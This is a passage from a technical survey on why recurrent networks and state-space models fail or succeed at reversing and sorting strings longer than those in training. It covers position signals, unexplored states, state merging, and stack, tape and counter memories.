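Interference also differs between recurrent layers. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained an LSTM and S4, the model from which S4D derives, to recognise which integers had occurred in a list of 64, 128 or 256, drawn from a vocabulary of 4,096. The LSTM remembered all positions about equally well, while S4 remembered the beginning best and was worst at recognising the last integers when tested straight after the list ended. This matches S4D's good recall of the first token in reversal.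 Two newer recurrent networks, Mamba and xLSTM, made no errors, so the task could not reveal any weak positions in them. Morita did not test positional encoding in this study.

Other recent work builds the position signal into the recurrent update. As *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) points out, a forget gate already provides a rough position signal, because what remains of a token depends on how long ago the network read it. A rotation is more precise. If the update rotates the state by a fixed angle at every step, a token stored ten steps ago has rotated by ten times that angle, so the network can read its age from the state even if nothing has faded. Many Transformers use the same idea in rotary position embedding, which rotates vectors by an angle proportional to their position. *TransXSSM* (2025) applies it to state-space layers so that they share one position signal with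 the attention layers in the same model.

*Mamba-3* (2026) proves that a state-space model with a complex-valued state is equivalent to one with a real-valued state and a rotary embedding whose angles depend on the input. Such a network could rotate its state only for certain tokens and so count them, whereas Morita's encoding advances by one step whatever the network reads.

A position signal does not always help, however. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) tested variants of this network on a task that requires combining a series of operations in order, regardless of when they arrive. Removing the rotary embedding made no difference at shorter lengths and improved the average result at longer ones.

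Morita's experiments cannot show whether the sinusoidal encoding has a similar drawback, because no test sequence was longer than those in training. A network trained on 64-token sequences receives step numbers up to 128, but reversing 100 tokens would take 200 steps. Learned vectors for steps 129 to 200 would be untrained. The sinusoidal formula gives a vector for every step, but *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* reports that a sinusoidal encoding sharply reduced accuracy at untrained lengths in a Transformer that reapplies the same layers.

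## Why a learned rule can fail beyond the trained lengths

Step numbers above 128 would be new to Morita's networks, but a long input can produce new values inside a network even without a position signal. A count can exceed every count in the training data, and the state as a whole can move into a region where training never corrected the answers. Researchers have used each possibility to explain length failure. Other work explains how some networks avoid the failure on tasks that need only a fixed number of states. These explanations differ on where errors should appear and which changes to training should help.

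### Rules that depend on a growing quantity

He and Wu compare two ways of reversing a string. One learner stores each token under its position, so the fifth token goes under "position 5", and answers by looking up the positions in descending order. The other adds one to a counter for each token it reads. For each token of its answer, it looks up the token it stored when the counter last had its current value, writes that token, and subtracts one from the counter.

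Both learners can reverse every string of up to 40 tokens. On a string of 50, the filing learner needs ten labels that it never used in training, and nothing in the training data determines what it will do with them. The other learner's counter also reaches new values, but its decisions depend only on whether two counter values are the same, which is either true or false at any length. By He and Wu's count, this learner can meet only eight situations, which differ in whether it is reading or writing, which token it receives and which token it finds in memory. All eight occur in strings of at most two tokens.

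If a network trained on strings of up to 40 tokens stores each token by its position, positions 41 to 50 of a 50-token string will be unfamiliar to it. Those tokens come first in the reversed output, so the network would guess the first ten output tokens and get the other 40 right. A network that can recall only the last 40 tokens would get the first 40 output tokens right and guess the last ten. On binary strings, where about half the guesses would be correct, both networks would get about 90% of tokens right, so the position of the first error distinguishes them better than average accuracy does. Of Wang's two LSTMs, only the one with attention tended to make errors early in the output, so storage by position is a more plausible explanation for that network's errors than for the other's.

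He and Wu formalise the contrast in a theorem. It covers any training length $N$ and any learner whose answers depend on a quantity that keeps growing with the input, such as a position, a count or a time. They prove that such a learner has a modified version that behaves identically on every input of up to $N$ tokens but gives a different answer on some longer one. They make this version by changing the learner's output only where the quantity has a value that no input of up to $N$ tokens produces. With $N = 40$, for example, the modified version of the filing learner could write the wrong bit whenever it looks up position 41. It would reverse all 2.2 trillion binary strings of up to 40 tokens correctly and make a mistake on every string of 41.

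He and Wu cite a precedent for this idea from philosophy. Saul Kripke invented an operation, "quus", that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has worked only with numbers below 57 has no evidence about which operation they have been using.

The theorem also gives a guarantee for learners whose situations come from a finite set. There is a length $N_{\text{teach}}$ such that any such learner that is correct up to that length is correct on every input its memory can hold. The proof relies on the number of possible rules being finite. A rule assigns one action to each situation, so eight situations and, say, six possible actions allow $6^8$ rules, or about 1.7 million. Each wrong rule has a shortest input on which it fails, and $N_{\text{teach}}$ is the length of the longest of these inputs.

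This guarantee is weak for a network like an LSTM. An LSTM with finite precision has a finite number of states, but He and Wu also prove that a learner can use spare states to count its input tokens and change its answers past a certain count. If the right procedure needs $k$ states, a learner with $(m+2)k$ states can be perfect up to length $m$ and wrong at length $m+1$. With $k = 2$, 84 states are enough to be perfect up to length 40 and wrong at 41. A network of 256 units that each store one bit has $2^{256}$ states. If training could produce any rule over that many states, $N_{\text{teach}}$ would be at least $2^{255} - 1$.

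The theorem also does not show which rule training will find. It proves that the examples fit more than one rule, but gradient descent favours some rules over others and may almost never reach one that changes at exactly length 41. Such a rule could in principle have fit the training examples for Wang's tiny networks too, yet those networks copied 10,000 letters without an error when they could write each letter immediately.

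An experimenter can test for this kind of dependence using only short inputs, by adding a constant to the growing quantity, for example by numbering the steps of a 64-token task from 101 instead of 1. If the answers change, the network is using the number, and its behaviour at greater lengths is in doubt. He and Wu gave step numbers to their own model, which has an external memory. The model ignored them after training on reversal, but after training on modular arithmetic it relied on them and failed at length 500. An LSTM's internal counter would be harder to shift, because the experimenter would first have to find it in the state.

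### How an end symbol leads an LSTM to track position

*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence that trained LSTMs track position, and that this harms them on long inputs. It compared LSTMs that had to predict an end symbol with LSTMs whose training sequences had none. The task was to predict the next bracket in balanced sequences with two kinds of bracket and a limited nesting depth. Because of the limit, a fixed number of states is enough at any length. With a maximum depth of 4, for instance, there are 31 possible combinations of open brackets.

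At the trained lengths, all the networks closed every bracket correctly. The networks then had to handle sequences about ten times as long. They passed at a given point if they put more than 80% of the probability for closing brackets on the right kind, and the score averages the pass rate over different distances between an opening bracket and its partner. The figures are medians of five runs:

| Maximum depth | Trained lengths | Tested lengths | Score with end symbol | Score without |
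|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Newman and colleagues investigated the failure by projecting the hidden states onto two dimensions. The states formed clusters that corresponded to the combinations of open brackets. In the networks with an end symbol, these clusters were elongated, and the state moved from one end of its cluster towards the other as the sequence went on. Beyond the trained lengths, the states piled up at the far ends or left the clusters, and the network no longer moved reliably from one cluster to the next. The failure thus involves both dependence on a growing quantity, here position, and states outside the trained region.

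Networks trained without the end symbol still tracked position to some extent. Newman and colleagues suggest that doing so still helps on the training data, because every bracket must be closed by the end of a sequence, so closing brackets become more common as the end approaches.

In a second experiment, encoder-decoder LSTMs turned commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. Once the end symbol became the most probable output, the decoder's state barely changed, so forcing the decoder to continue did not produce the right actions. Given the correct output length, networks trained without an end symbol did up to 40% better than those trained with one. The benefit was less consistent in German-to-English translation.

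Wang's decoders learned to write an end symbol after 6 to 15 letters, so both problems could have affected them. But the end symbol can't be the whole cause, because the networks of Delétang and colleagues also failed on longer reversals, even though they never predict where the answer ends.

### States that training never reached

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, focus on the state as a whole. A recurrent network's output depends on the current token and the state. Tokens late in a long text look much like earlier ones, but the states may differ. According to their unexplored-states hypothesis, a network that trains for long enough on short sequences fits itself to the states those sequences produce, and does badly when a longer input produces different ones.

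Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's evidence comes from language models with linear recurrent updates, mainly Mamba-2, a state-space model. The released versions were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, always starting from a state of zeros. In a version with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192, mostly because of a few parts of the state. When Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained their own models, shorter training sequences made failure beyond the trained length more likely, and larger models needed longer sequences to avoid it. More training also made one model worse on longer texts. This model, with 85 million parameters and training sequences of 1,024 tokens, began to fail on them only after about 13 billion training tokens, which is consistent with overfitting to a limited set of states.

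They also measured how much the beginning of a text still affects a prediction far into it. If $q(\cdot \mid x_{0:T})$ gives the probabilities of the next token after the whole text and $q(\cdot \mid x_{t:T})$ gives them after the text from position $t$ onwards, the measure is

$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \big| q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T}) \big|$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 if removing the first $t$ tokens changes nothing and 1 if it changes the prediction completely. For ordinary text, tokens from thousands of positions ago should matter little. In the Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, after 8,192 tokens, the first few still had a large effect. The model was failing because traces of the beginning interfered with its use of recent text. A network that fails at reversal because it has lost the early tokens has nearly the opposite problem.

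If unfamiliar states are the cause, a model should improve when it trains from such states, even if its training sequences stay short. In a layer with a linear update, starting from a state $h_0$ other than zero simply adds a term to the usual state:

$$h_t = h_t^{\text{zero}} + A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_1 h_0$$

Here $h_t^{\text{zero}}$ is the state the layer would have reached from zeros with the same layer inputs, and the matrices $A$ determine how much of the old state survives each step. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four ways of choosing the starting state. For each, they gave three released Mamba-2 models 100 further training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, and tested them on texts of up to 32,000 tokens:

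| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | slightly better | still fails | still fails |
| noise with the mean and variance of real final states | much better | much better | still fails |
| final state of a different sequence ("state passing") | works to 32,000 | works to 32,000 | works to 32,000 |
| final state of the previous chunk of the same text | works to 32,000 | works to 32,000 | works to 32,000 |

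The models did better the closer their starting states were to those produced by real text. The last method, truncated backpropagation through time, cuts a long text into chunks and carries the state, but not the error signal, from one chunk to the next. State passing uses unrelated sequences and worked about as well, so the models did not need to see long texts in order. With 500 extra training steps, the models could handle sequences of up to 128,000 tokens.

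These results strongly support the hypothesis for language models of this type, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did not test LSTMs or GRUs. The reversal experiments also show no sign that longer training worsens performance beyond the trained lengths. The LSTMs of Delétang and colleagues did about as well on longer strings as He and Wu's, which had far less training but had not mastered the trained lengths.

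### Low loss and exact recall

In the main experiments of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, a model counts as generalising if its perplexity beyond the trained length is no higher than its lowest perplexity within that length. As they point out, a model could meet that standard by using only the latest 2,048 tokens. This would do little harm on ordinary text, but in reversal the model could not recover any earlier tokens. Perplexity is also an average, so a few bad predictions hardly change it, whereas a single wrong token makes a reversal incorrect.

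They therefore added tasks that require older information. In one, the model had to find a five-digit number hidden in repetitive filler text. A model with 780 million parameters, trained for this task on sequences of 2,048 tokens with the fitted noise, found the number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. The model can evidently retain information for that long, but this task requires it to keep only one item, which is identifiable as important when it arrives.

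Copying is much closer to reversal. Models with 45 million parameters were trained from scratch on a million sequences of 50 to 100 tokens, then tested on copying sequences of 300. State passing substantially raised the share of correct characters, from 27% to 47%, but the models still got an average of 159 characters wrong per answer at only three times the longest trained length.

State passing may suit such tasks less well because it starts the network from the final state of an earlier training sequence. In the hidden-number task, that state comes right after the model has revealed the number and may not be a sensible place to start reading, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used noise instead. Reversal has the same difficulty, because its final state comes after the network has written its answer, whereas the network needs to practise reading a 41st token with 40 others already stored.

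### How equivalent states merge

Some recurrent networks become exact far beyond their training lengths. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a simple RNN with 100 ReLU units on the parity task, using all binary strings of up to 10 tokens. After training, it was correct on strings of up to 10,000 tokens.

At every stage of training, they recorded the state after each training string and treated states that were almost identical as one. They could then draw the network as an automaton, with an arrow from each state to the state that follows when a 0 or a 1 arrives. The drawing changed in a regular order:

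1. At the start, the weights are small, so the network has only a few distinct states and its outputs are arbitrary.
2. As the network learns the training strings, each string gets a state of its own. The drawing becomes a tree that branches at every token, and the network has in effect memorised its answers.
3. When the training error approaches zero, branches of the tree begin to merge.
4. Eventually every arrow leads to a state that is already in the drawing. The automaton is then finite, and the error on long strings drops at all lengths at the same time.

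The strings 00 and 11 illustrate why states merge. Both contain an even number of 1s, and the right answers are the same whatever follows them. If the network already answers well after 11 but not after 00, training can improve the answers after 00 by moving its state towards the state for 11, because similar states produce similar outputs. Once the two states coincide, the network treats the strings identically from then on.

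For two states that start close together, van Rossem and Saxe derive the squared distance between them at the end of training:

$$\|dh\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{high}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A_{\text{high}}^2 + A_{\text{low}}^2}$$

The term $A_{\text{low}}$ measures how much the correct outputs differ after the two strings. If they differ after any shared continuation in the training data, $A_{\text{low}}$ is above zero and the states remain apart. If they always agree, $A_{\text{low}}$ is zero and the distance depends on $A_{\text{high}}$, which is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of shared continuations. When that makes $A_{\text{high}}$ negative, the final distance is zero. For strings that always agree, the condition becomes roughly

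$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

where $C$ is a constant for the network, $N$ is the number of shared continuations, $n$ is the length of the shortest one, $m$ is the length of the shorter string, and $G$, which is below 1, is the scale of the initial weights. Merging is therefore easier for long strings, with plenty of data and with small initial weights.

The experiments support this. All 103,460 pairs of merged states belonged to strings with the same correct outputs under every continuation. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the initial weights, accuracy on strings of 100 tokens rose from 50% to 100% at a sharp boundary. Networks on both sides of the boundary fitted their training data, so training error did not indicate which ones would generalise.

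Some pairs of states that could have merged did not, and the trained network had more than the two states that parity requires. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced the diagram to the two-state machine. The results were similar with tanh in place of ReLU and on random finite-state tasks with up to seven states. However, the theory models only two nearby states at a time and leaves out noise, regularisation and the influence of all the other states.

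Gated networks do not always become exact on finite-state tasks either. In *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, Thornton, Shey and Su (2026) trained GRUs on a ten-state task related to parity, in which the network adds up digits and outputs the last digit of the running total at every step. The training sequences had lengths 5 to 20. The GRUs averaged 96.8% accuracy at ten times the longest trained length, but the same GRUs scored only 10% to 30% at two million tokens, where guessing would score 10%.

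Thornton and colleagues also tested a recurrent network that they developed at a robotics company. It averaged 96.6% accuracy at ten times the trained length, no better than the GRUs, but six of its ten runs made no errors at two million tokens. The other four consistently applied wrong rules. The behaviour of one of these changed at about 2,700 tokens, and its accuracy settled at 67.6%. A test at 2,000 tokens could not have distinguished a run that would later change in this way from one whose rule holds at every length, much like the twins in He and Wu's theorem. Van Rossem and Saxe's report of exact performance at 10,000 tokens is more convincing because they also extracted the automaton, although their extraction method ignores very small differences between states.

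### Why reversal cannot become a finite automaton

The states reached after two strings can merge only if the same outputs are correct after both, whatever comes next. In reversal, this is never true of two different strings of the same length. For binary strings, the tree of states must therefore keep all 1,024 branches at length 10 and all 1.1 trillion at length 40, so it can never be reduced to a finite-state machine.

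Sorting lies in between. Strings with the same tokens in a different order can merge into one state, so for five kinds of token at length 40, about $9 \times 10^{27}$ strings need only 135,751 states. But the number of states also grows with length, so a network can learn from merging to ignore order without learning a counter that works at every length.

Merging some states might still help with reversal. After reading 011 and writing 11, a network has only the 0 left to write, just as if it had read 0 alone. If those two states merged, writing a token would exactly undo reading it, as in a stack, and the same step could work at every depth. Van Rossem and Saxe's experiments cover only finite-state tasks, so they provide no evidence on whether training produces such mergers.

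Unfamiliar states cannot by themselves explain why networks fail to reverse long strings, as the same count of states shows. In the experiment of Delétang and colleagues, the network can have reached fewer than three billion different states while reading the training strings, but exact reversal at length 40 needs 1.1 trillion. A network that correctly reverses new 40-token strings therefore works almost entirely in states it has never been in. It can do so if the new states combine familiar parts, such as a 0 or a 1 in a place that has held both before. The difficulty at length 41 is that the network may need a place it has never used. A stack avoids this because reading or writing a token involves only the top, however many tokens lie below.

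### Which lengths the training data contain

The choice of trained lengths can matter as much as the longest one. Mul and Zuidema (2019), in *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, trained recurrent networks to read two sentences of an artificial language and name the logical relation between them, such as equivalence or contradiction. A sentence has five words, as in "all Europeans like some Italians", plus one for every "not". The networks trained on about 30,000 pairs with sentences of 5, 7 or 8 words and then had to judge pairs with sentences of 6 or 9:

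| Network | New pairs, all lengths in training | Lengths 6 and 9, after training on 5, 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 87.3% | 28.8% |
| GRU | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| LSTM | 94.6% | 88.8% |

After training on lengths 5 to 7, by contrast, all three networks did badly on lengths 8 and 9, though Mul and Zuidema give no figures for this. They suggest that skipping length 6 enabled the GRU and the LSTM to handle new lengths.

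However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gap. The more successful networks also trained on longer sentences, with up to three "nots" instead of two, and one of their two test lengths lay between trained lengths. Six-word sentences probably account for most of the score, because "not" can appear in four places in the examples, giving four patterns with one "not" and only one with four. If the test sentences were an even sample, about a third of the pairs would include a nine-word sentence, so the GRU would have had to get many of those right to reach 90.4%. Training on every length from 5 to 8 and testing only on 9 would show whether the gap matters.

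LSTMs that count generalise better when trained on longer strings and a wider range of lengths. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) reports that widening the range of training lengths let LSTMs recognise strings far beyond that range. For strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, training on the range from 50 to 100 worked slightly better than training on the other two ranges tested. Those LSTMs also recognised most of the shorter strings, which they had never seen, but always failed on the shortest one.

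A network trained to reverse strings of 6 to 15 letters is in the state for a three-letter string every time it has read three letters, but it never has to start writing from that state. This may be why Wang's LSTM did so much worse on strings shorter than those in its training data.

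## Recurrent networks with stacks, tapes and pointers

An ordinary recurrent network has to learn how to store tokens as well as when to store and return them. Researchers can instead give the network a ready-made store, such as a stack or a tape, and train it only to operate that store. Such networks can reverse strings far longer than those in training, but a memory that makes reversal easy may not help much with sorting.

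### A stack that gradient descent can train

A computer program either pushes a token onto a stack or does not. Gradient descent can't learn such an all-or-nothing choice directly, because it works through small changes to the weights, and a small change usually leaves the choice as it was. A differentiable stack therefore mixes the possible actions. At each step, the network outputs a vector $v_t$ to store and three weights, for push, pop and no action, which add up to 1. If $S_t[i]$ is the content of cell $i$ after step $t$, with cell 1 at the top, then

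$$S_t[i] = a_{\text{push}}\,S_{t-1}[i-1] + a_{\text{pop}}\,S_{t-1}[i+1] + a_{\text{none}}\,S_{t-1}[i]$$

where $S_{t-1}[0]$ stands for the new vector $v_t$. The new stack is the weighted average of the three stacks that the three actions would have produced.

To reverse 8, 29, 2, the network puts nearly all the weight on push while it reads and on pop while it writes:

| Step | Network reads | Main action | Network writes | Stack afterwards, top first |
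|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | push | | 8 |
| 2 | 29 | push | | 29, 8 |
| 3 | 2 | push | | 2, 29, 8 |
| 4 | blank | pop | 2 | 29, 8 |
| 5 | blank | pop | 29 | 8 |
| 6 | blank | pop | 8 | empty |

Suppose the pushes are exact but each pop has a weight of 0.9, with 0.1 on no action. After step 4, the top cell contains 90% of the vector for 29 and 10% of the vector for 2. After step 5, it contains 81% of the vector for 8, 18% of the vector for 29 and 1% of the vector for 2. With a pop weight of $p$, the right token makes up $p^k$ of the top cell after $k$ pops. At $p = 0.99$, this share is 68% after 39 pops, which is enough to tell a 0 from a 1, but less than 1% after 499 pops. At $p = 0.999$, it is still 61% after 499 pops. Training on short strings therefore doesn't force a network to operate its stack precisely enough for long ones, just as it doesn't force an LSTM to bring its forget gates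 close enough to 1.

Experiments with external stacks go back at least to 1992. Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) trained LSTMs to control differentiable stacks and queues, and Joulin and Mikolov (2015) proposed the simpler design with mixed actions described here. Hao and colleagues (2018), whose stack network reversed long strings perfectly in the experiment mentioned earlier, found that networks with LSTM controllers were harder to train.

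### Scores on reversal and sorting

The Stack-RNN of Delétang and colleagues uses Joulin and Mikolov's stack. Its controller, the part that chooses the actions, is a simple RNN with 256 units, and each stack cell holds eight numbers. The Tape-RNN has the same controller but replaces the stack with a tape that has a movable head. At each step, it mixes five actions. Three write to the current cell and then move the head one cell left, one cell right or not at all. The other two move the head left or right by the length of the input without writing.

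Delétang and colleagues trained and tested both at the same lengths as their other networks. They also gave the stack to an LSTM and tested a nondeterministic stack, which keeps track of many possible stacks at once:

| Network | Reversal, best run | Reversal, mean | Sorting, best run | Sorting, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-RNN | 100.0% | 96.2% | 78.1% | 56.6% |
| Tape-RNN | 100.0% | 90.7% | 70.7% | 33.6% |
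| Stack-LSTM | 100.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 81.7% |
| RNN with nondeterministic stack | 62.4% | 61.6% | 41.7% | 25.9% |

The best Stack-RNN and the best Tape-RNN reversed strings perfectly but sorted less well than the best plain LSTM, which scored 99.3% on sorting. Both also scored below the roughly 90% that a program could get on sorting by counting only the length of the input.

The Stack-RNN learned the expected procedure for reversal. On a string of 100 tokens, Delétang and colleagues found that it pushed until the first blank and then popped until the end. The controller's states clustered by the last token read, so the controller was not storing the rest of the string. Because the controller reads only the top of the stack, they could train it with a stack of 128 cells and enlarge the stack for longer tests without changing what the controller had learned.

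Whether a Stack-RNN generalised still depended on the training run and the length of the training strings. The Stack-RNN's mean of 96.2% and standard deviation of 12.1 points are consistent with nine perfect runs and one at 62%. A simple RNN without a stack also scores 62% at best, so one network may never have learned to use its stack. When the training strings had fewer than ten tokens, none of the Stack-RNNs generalised. Delétang and colleagues suggest that these networks memorised the small set of possible strings.

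A more powerful memory can be a disadvantage. The nondeterministic stack can do everything an ordinary stack can, but the controller has to choose among up to 24 actions, and the network reversed strings no better than a simple RNN without a stack.

The Tape-RNN's best scores come from a wider search than the Stack-RNN's. Delétang and colleagues also varied the number of tapes and the number of extra steps between reading and writing, which gave the Tape-RNN 180 runs per task compared with 30 for the Stack-RNN. On a related task, writing a string twice in its original order, the best Tape-RNN scored 100% and the best Stack-RNN 52.8%, because a stack can only return tokens in reverse order. The Tape-RNN's jumps by the length of the input, which Delétang and colleagues built in by hand, are useful for this task.

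### Why a stack does not help much with sorting

After a network pushes 2, 0, 1 onto a stack, the 1 is on top, but the sorted output must start with the 0 beneath it. To reach the 0, the network would have to remove the 1 and keep it somewhere else. Sorting a long string this way takes repeated passes over the tokens, but the network has only one step for each token it reads or writes. Counting the tokens by kind avoids the repeated passes, but sorting five kinds of token takes four counts, and the height of a single stack can represent only one.

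According to Delétang and colleagues, the Stack-RNN nevertheless counted by mixing push with no action, which stored increased counts while keeping earlier ones. It later mixed pop with no action to reduce the counts. When it reached the highest token, it mostly left the stack unchanged, because that token fills the rest of the answer. Reversal needs only weights near 0 and 1, but this method requires intermediate weights at every step, which are as sensitive to small errors as those of a GRU that counts in small steps.

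The answer format also affected sorting. When the network read its own previous output token instead of a blank, its best sorting score fell from 78.1% to 52.8%, while its best reversal score stayed at 100%.

A network with four tapes could in principle use its head positions as counters. Delétang and colleagues included four tapes in their search but found no run above 70.7%. They suspect that with such a limited set of actions, the right series of actions for a task can be long and therefore hard to find.

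The Stack-LSTM has both kinds of memory, since its controller can count and its stack can return tokens in reverse order. Its best runs almost match the better of the more specialised models on each task. A stack therefore doesn't prevent a network from sorting, but it can't make up for a simple RNN's lack of counters. The Stack-LSTM's mean sorting score is 81.7%, close to the 79.4% of the LSTM without a stack. Both scores vary by about 20 points between seeds, so there is no sign that the stack helped or harmed sorting.

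### Counters that the network cannot read

He and Wu propose a different external memory, which can work as a stack, a tape or a set of counts. It consists of a list of records, one for each step, and several cyclic counters that they call clocks. The controller, a GRU with 256 units, moves each counter by up to two places forwards or backwards, or resets it to zero. It never receives a counter's value. Instead, it can look up what it recorded when a counter last showed a particular value. If $g_t$ is the value at step $t$ and $\delta$ a fixed offset, the lookup returns the record from step

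$$s_t = \max\{\, s < t : g_s = g_t + \delta \,\}$$

and also indicates whether any such record exists. A gate, which the network learns, determines which records each lookup may return.

With an offset of zero, the controller can reverse a string using the counter procedure described earlier. For the string 8, 29, 2, it records the tokens at counter values 1, 2 and 3, then looks them up as it moves the counter from 3 back to 1. Moving the counter forward corresponds to a push and moving it back to a pop. If the controller instead resets the counter and moves forward again, it copies the string in its original order.

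Each counter is a set of rings that all turn together. In training, the rings have 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions. No two of these numbers share a factor, so the combination of positions repeats only after

$$2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 \times 11 = 2{,}310$$

steps, although the rings have just 28 positions in total. The controller's decisions don't depend on how many values a counter has, so He and Wu can replace the rings with larger ones after training.

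Exact lookups have no useful gradient, so He and Wu begin training with a blurred version. Each counter holds a probability for every possible position of its rings, and each lookup returns a weighted average of records. A temperature setting falls during training, which concentrates the weights, and in the last twelfth the moves are exact. At test time the counters are whole numbers and every lookup returns one record or nothing, so memory errors can't build up gradually as they can in a differentiable stack.

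The main experiments used the same 15 tasks as Delétang and colleagues, with a machine that had three counters and made 36 lookups per step. Of the 30 runs that fitted lengths up to 40, 27 scored at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. When He and Wu disabled the lookups in the three reversal machines, accuracy on strings of the trained lengths fell to 50–53%, so the controllers must have relied on the records rather than their own states.

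### From five tokens to a million

He and Wu repeated the reversal experiment with shorter training strings. They then gave most of the trained machines rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, which repeat only after 1,062,347 steps, and tested each machine on one random string of a million tokens:

| Longest training string | Accuracy at lengths 41–500, three runs | Runs that reversed a million tokens without error |
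|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2%, 97.3%, 50.7% | none |
| 5 | 100% in each | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | 100% in each | 2 of 3 |
| 20 | 100% in each | not tested |
| 40 | 100% in each | 3 of 3 |

Only 62 binary strings have five tokens or fewer, so the network had very little variety to learn from, although two tokens are enough to produce every situation the correct procedure has to handle. The single failure after training on up to ten tokens was related to the limited size of the counters. That machine compared counter values that differed by up to three times the string's length, and it made 346 errors on the million tokens. With unlimited counters it made none.

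Even so, the machines trained on strings of up to three tokens failed. He and Wu attribute such failures to spare capacity in the controller. A GRU with 256 units can hold three tokens in its state and answer without using the memory properly, which works for all 14 possible training strings but for few longer ones. Delétang and colleagues make a similar suggestion about Stack-RNNs trained on fewer than ten tokens.

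He and Wu gave each run up to six attempts and kept the first that got at least 99% of tokens right on strings of the trained lengths. They did not use the longer test strings to make this choice, but the result is for the best network from a procedure that allows restarts, and a single attempt may be less reliable.

### Sorting with cyclic counters

He and Wu wrote by hand a procedure that sorts $k$ kinds of token with $k-1$ counters. The first counter counts the 0s, the second counts the 0s and 1s together, and so on. At the end of the input, these totals give the positions in the output where one kind of token ends. For the string 3, 1, 3, 0, the totals are 1, 2 and 2, so the output has a 0 in position 1, a 1 in position 2, no 2s, and 3s in the remaining positions. While writing, the machine resets one counter, uses it to count output tokens, and moves to the next kind of token whenever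 that count matches one of the recorded totals.

Even with enough counters, only one run in three learned to sort perfectly, as described earlier. For five kinds of token, the mean scores at longer lengths were:

| Counters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score over three runs | 33.7% | 52.6% | 58.9% | 77.6% |

He and Wu leave open whether exact sorting requires $k-1$ counters. Even one counter would allow a much better approximation than training found, so the low scores with fewer than $k-1$ counters are not evidence of a limit. The machine could advance the counter once for every five input tokens and then, while writing, move it back and forth over that distance, changing to the next kind of token at each end. This would divide the output into fifths and score about 90%.

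The plain LSTMs in He and Wu's experiments did better on average, at 90.6%, but none sorted perfectly, whereas one of the three machines with four counters made no errors on any test string. The external counters can make sorting exact, but learning to use them is harder than learning approximate counts in an LSTM's cell.

### Tests with blurred matching and step numbers

He and Wu argue that a lookup must test for an exact match, because a partial match depends on the distance between two counter values, which grows as the input gets longer. To test this, they trained machines whose lookups stayed blurred throughout. All of them fitted lengths up to 40. At length 500, the three reversal machines scored 61.7%, 50.7% and 71.0%, while machines trained on modular arithmetic, a finite-state task that needs no external memory, still scored at least 99.2%.

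The design changed two things at once by blurring both the counters' moves and the lookups. The blurred lookups also had a weakness that follows from the constants in the paper. A blurred lookup subtracts 8 from a record's score for each ring that disagrees and adds 0.05 for each step the record is more recent. After 210 steps, four of the five rings are back in the same positions. A record made 210 steps after the right one therefore loses 8 points for the fifth ring but gains 10.5 for being more recent, and outweighs the right one.

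On a string of 500 tokens, this would affect the first 290. If half of those were correct by chance, a machine that moved its counter one place per token without any blur would score 71%, the same as the best of the three runs. The problem would appear only on strings longer than 210 tokens, so it can't arise on strings of 40.

This explanation partly supports He and Wu, because the time since a token arrived grows with the input. In the exact machine, recency matters only when two records both match. But the calculation suggests that the failure depends on the chosen constants. Blurred access to memory does not always prevent length generalisation. The Stack-RNN also mixes its actions, yet it reverses strings of up to 500 tokens perfectly, presumably because training can push its weights close to 0 and 1.

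He and Wu also trained machines whose controller received the step number, divided by 40, and applied the shift test described earlier. They shifted the number by up to 460 steps on short inputs and counted how many answer tokens changed:

| Task | Answer tokens changed by the shift, three runs | Accuracy at length 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Binary addition | 20.1%, 2.6%, 4.6% | 95.3%, 99.7%, 99.5% |
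| Modular arithmetic | 55.1%, 32.8%, 40.2% | 32.8%, 67.2%, 28.9% |

The reversal results show that giving a network a growing number does no harm if the network learns a rule that ignores it. The addition results show that a network can also make some use of the number and lose little accuracy. In modular arithmetic, the number itself reduced accuracy, since machines without it score at least 99.8% on longer inputs.

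He and Wu also let the controller read the positions of its counters' rings. Reversal was still perfect at length 500 in all three runs, and shifting the counters didn't change any answers. Hiding the counters guarantees that the controller can't use their values, but this turned out to be unnecessary for reversal.

### How much of the solution is built in

He and Wu state that they built the memory from their theory and that the machine learns only the controller. For reversal, most of the solution was therefore in place before training. The lookup finds what the network recorded when a counter last had a given value, which is the same as a stack if the counter moves forwards and then backwards. They also fixed the exact matching, the possible moves and the rule that the lookup returns the latest matching record by hand. Even the initial weights favour moving every counter forward by one,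 which is what a counter should do while the machine reads a string.

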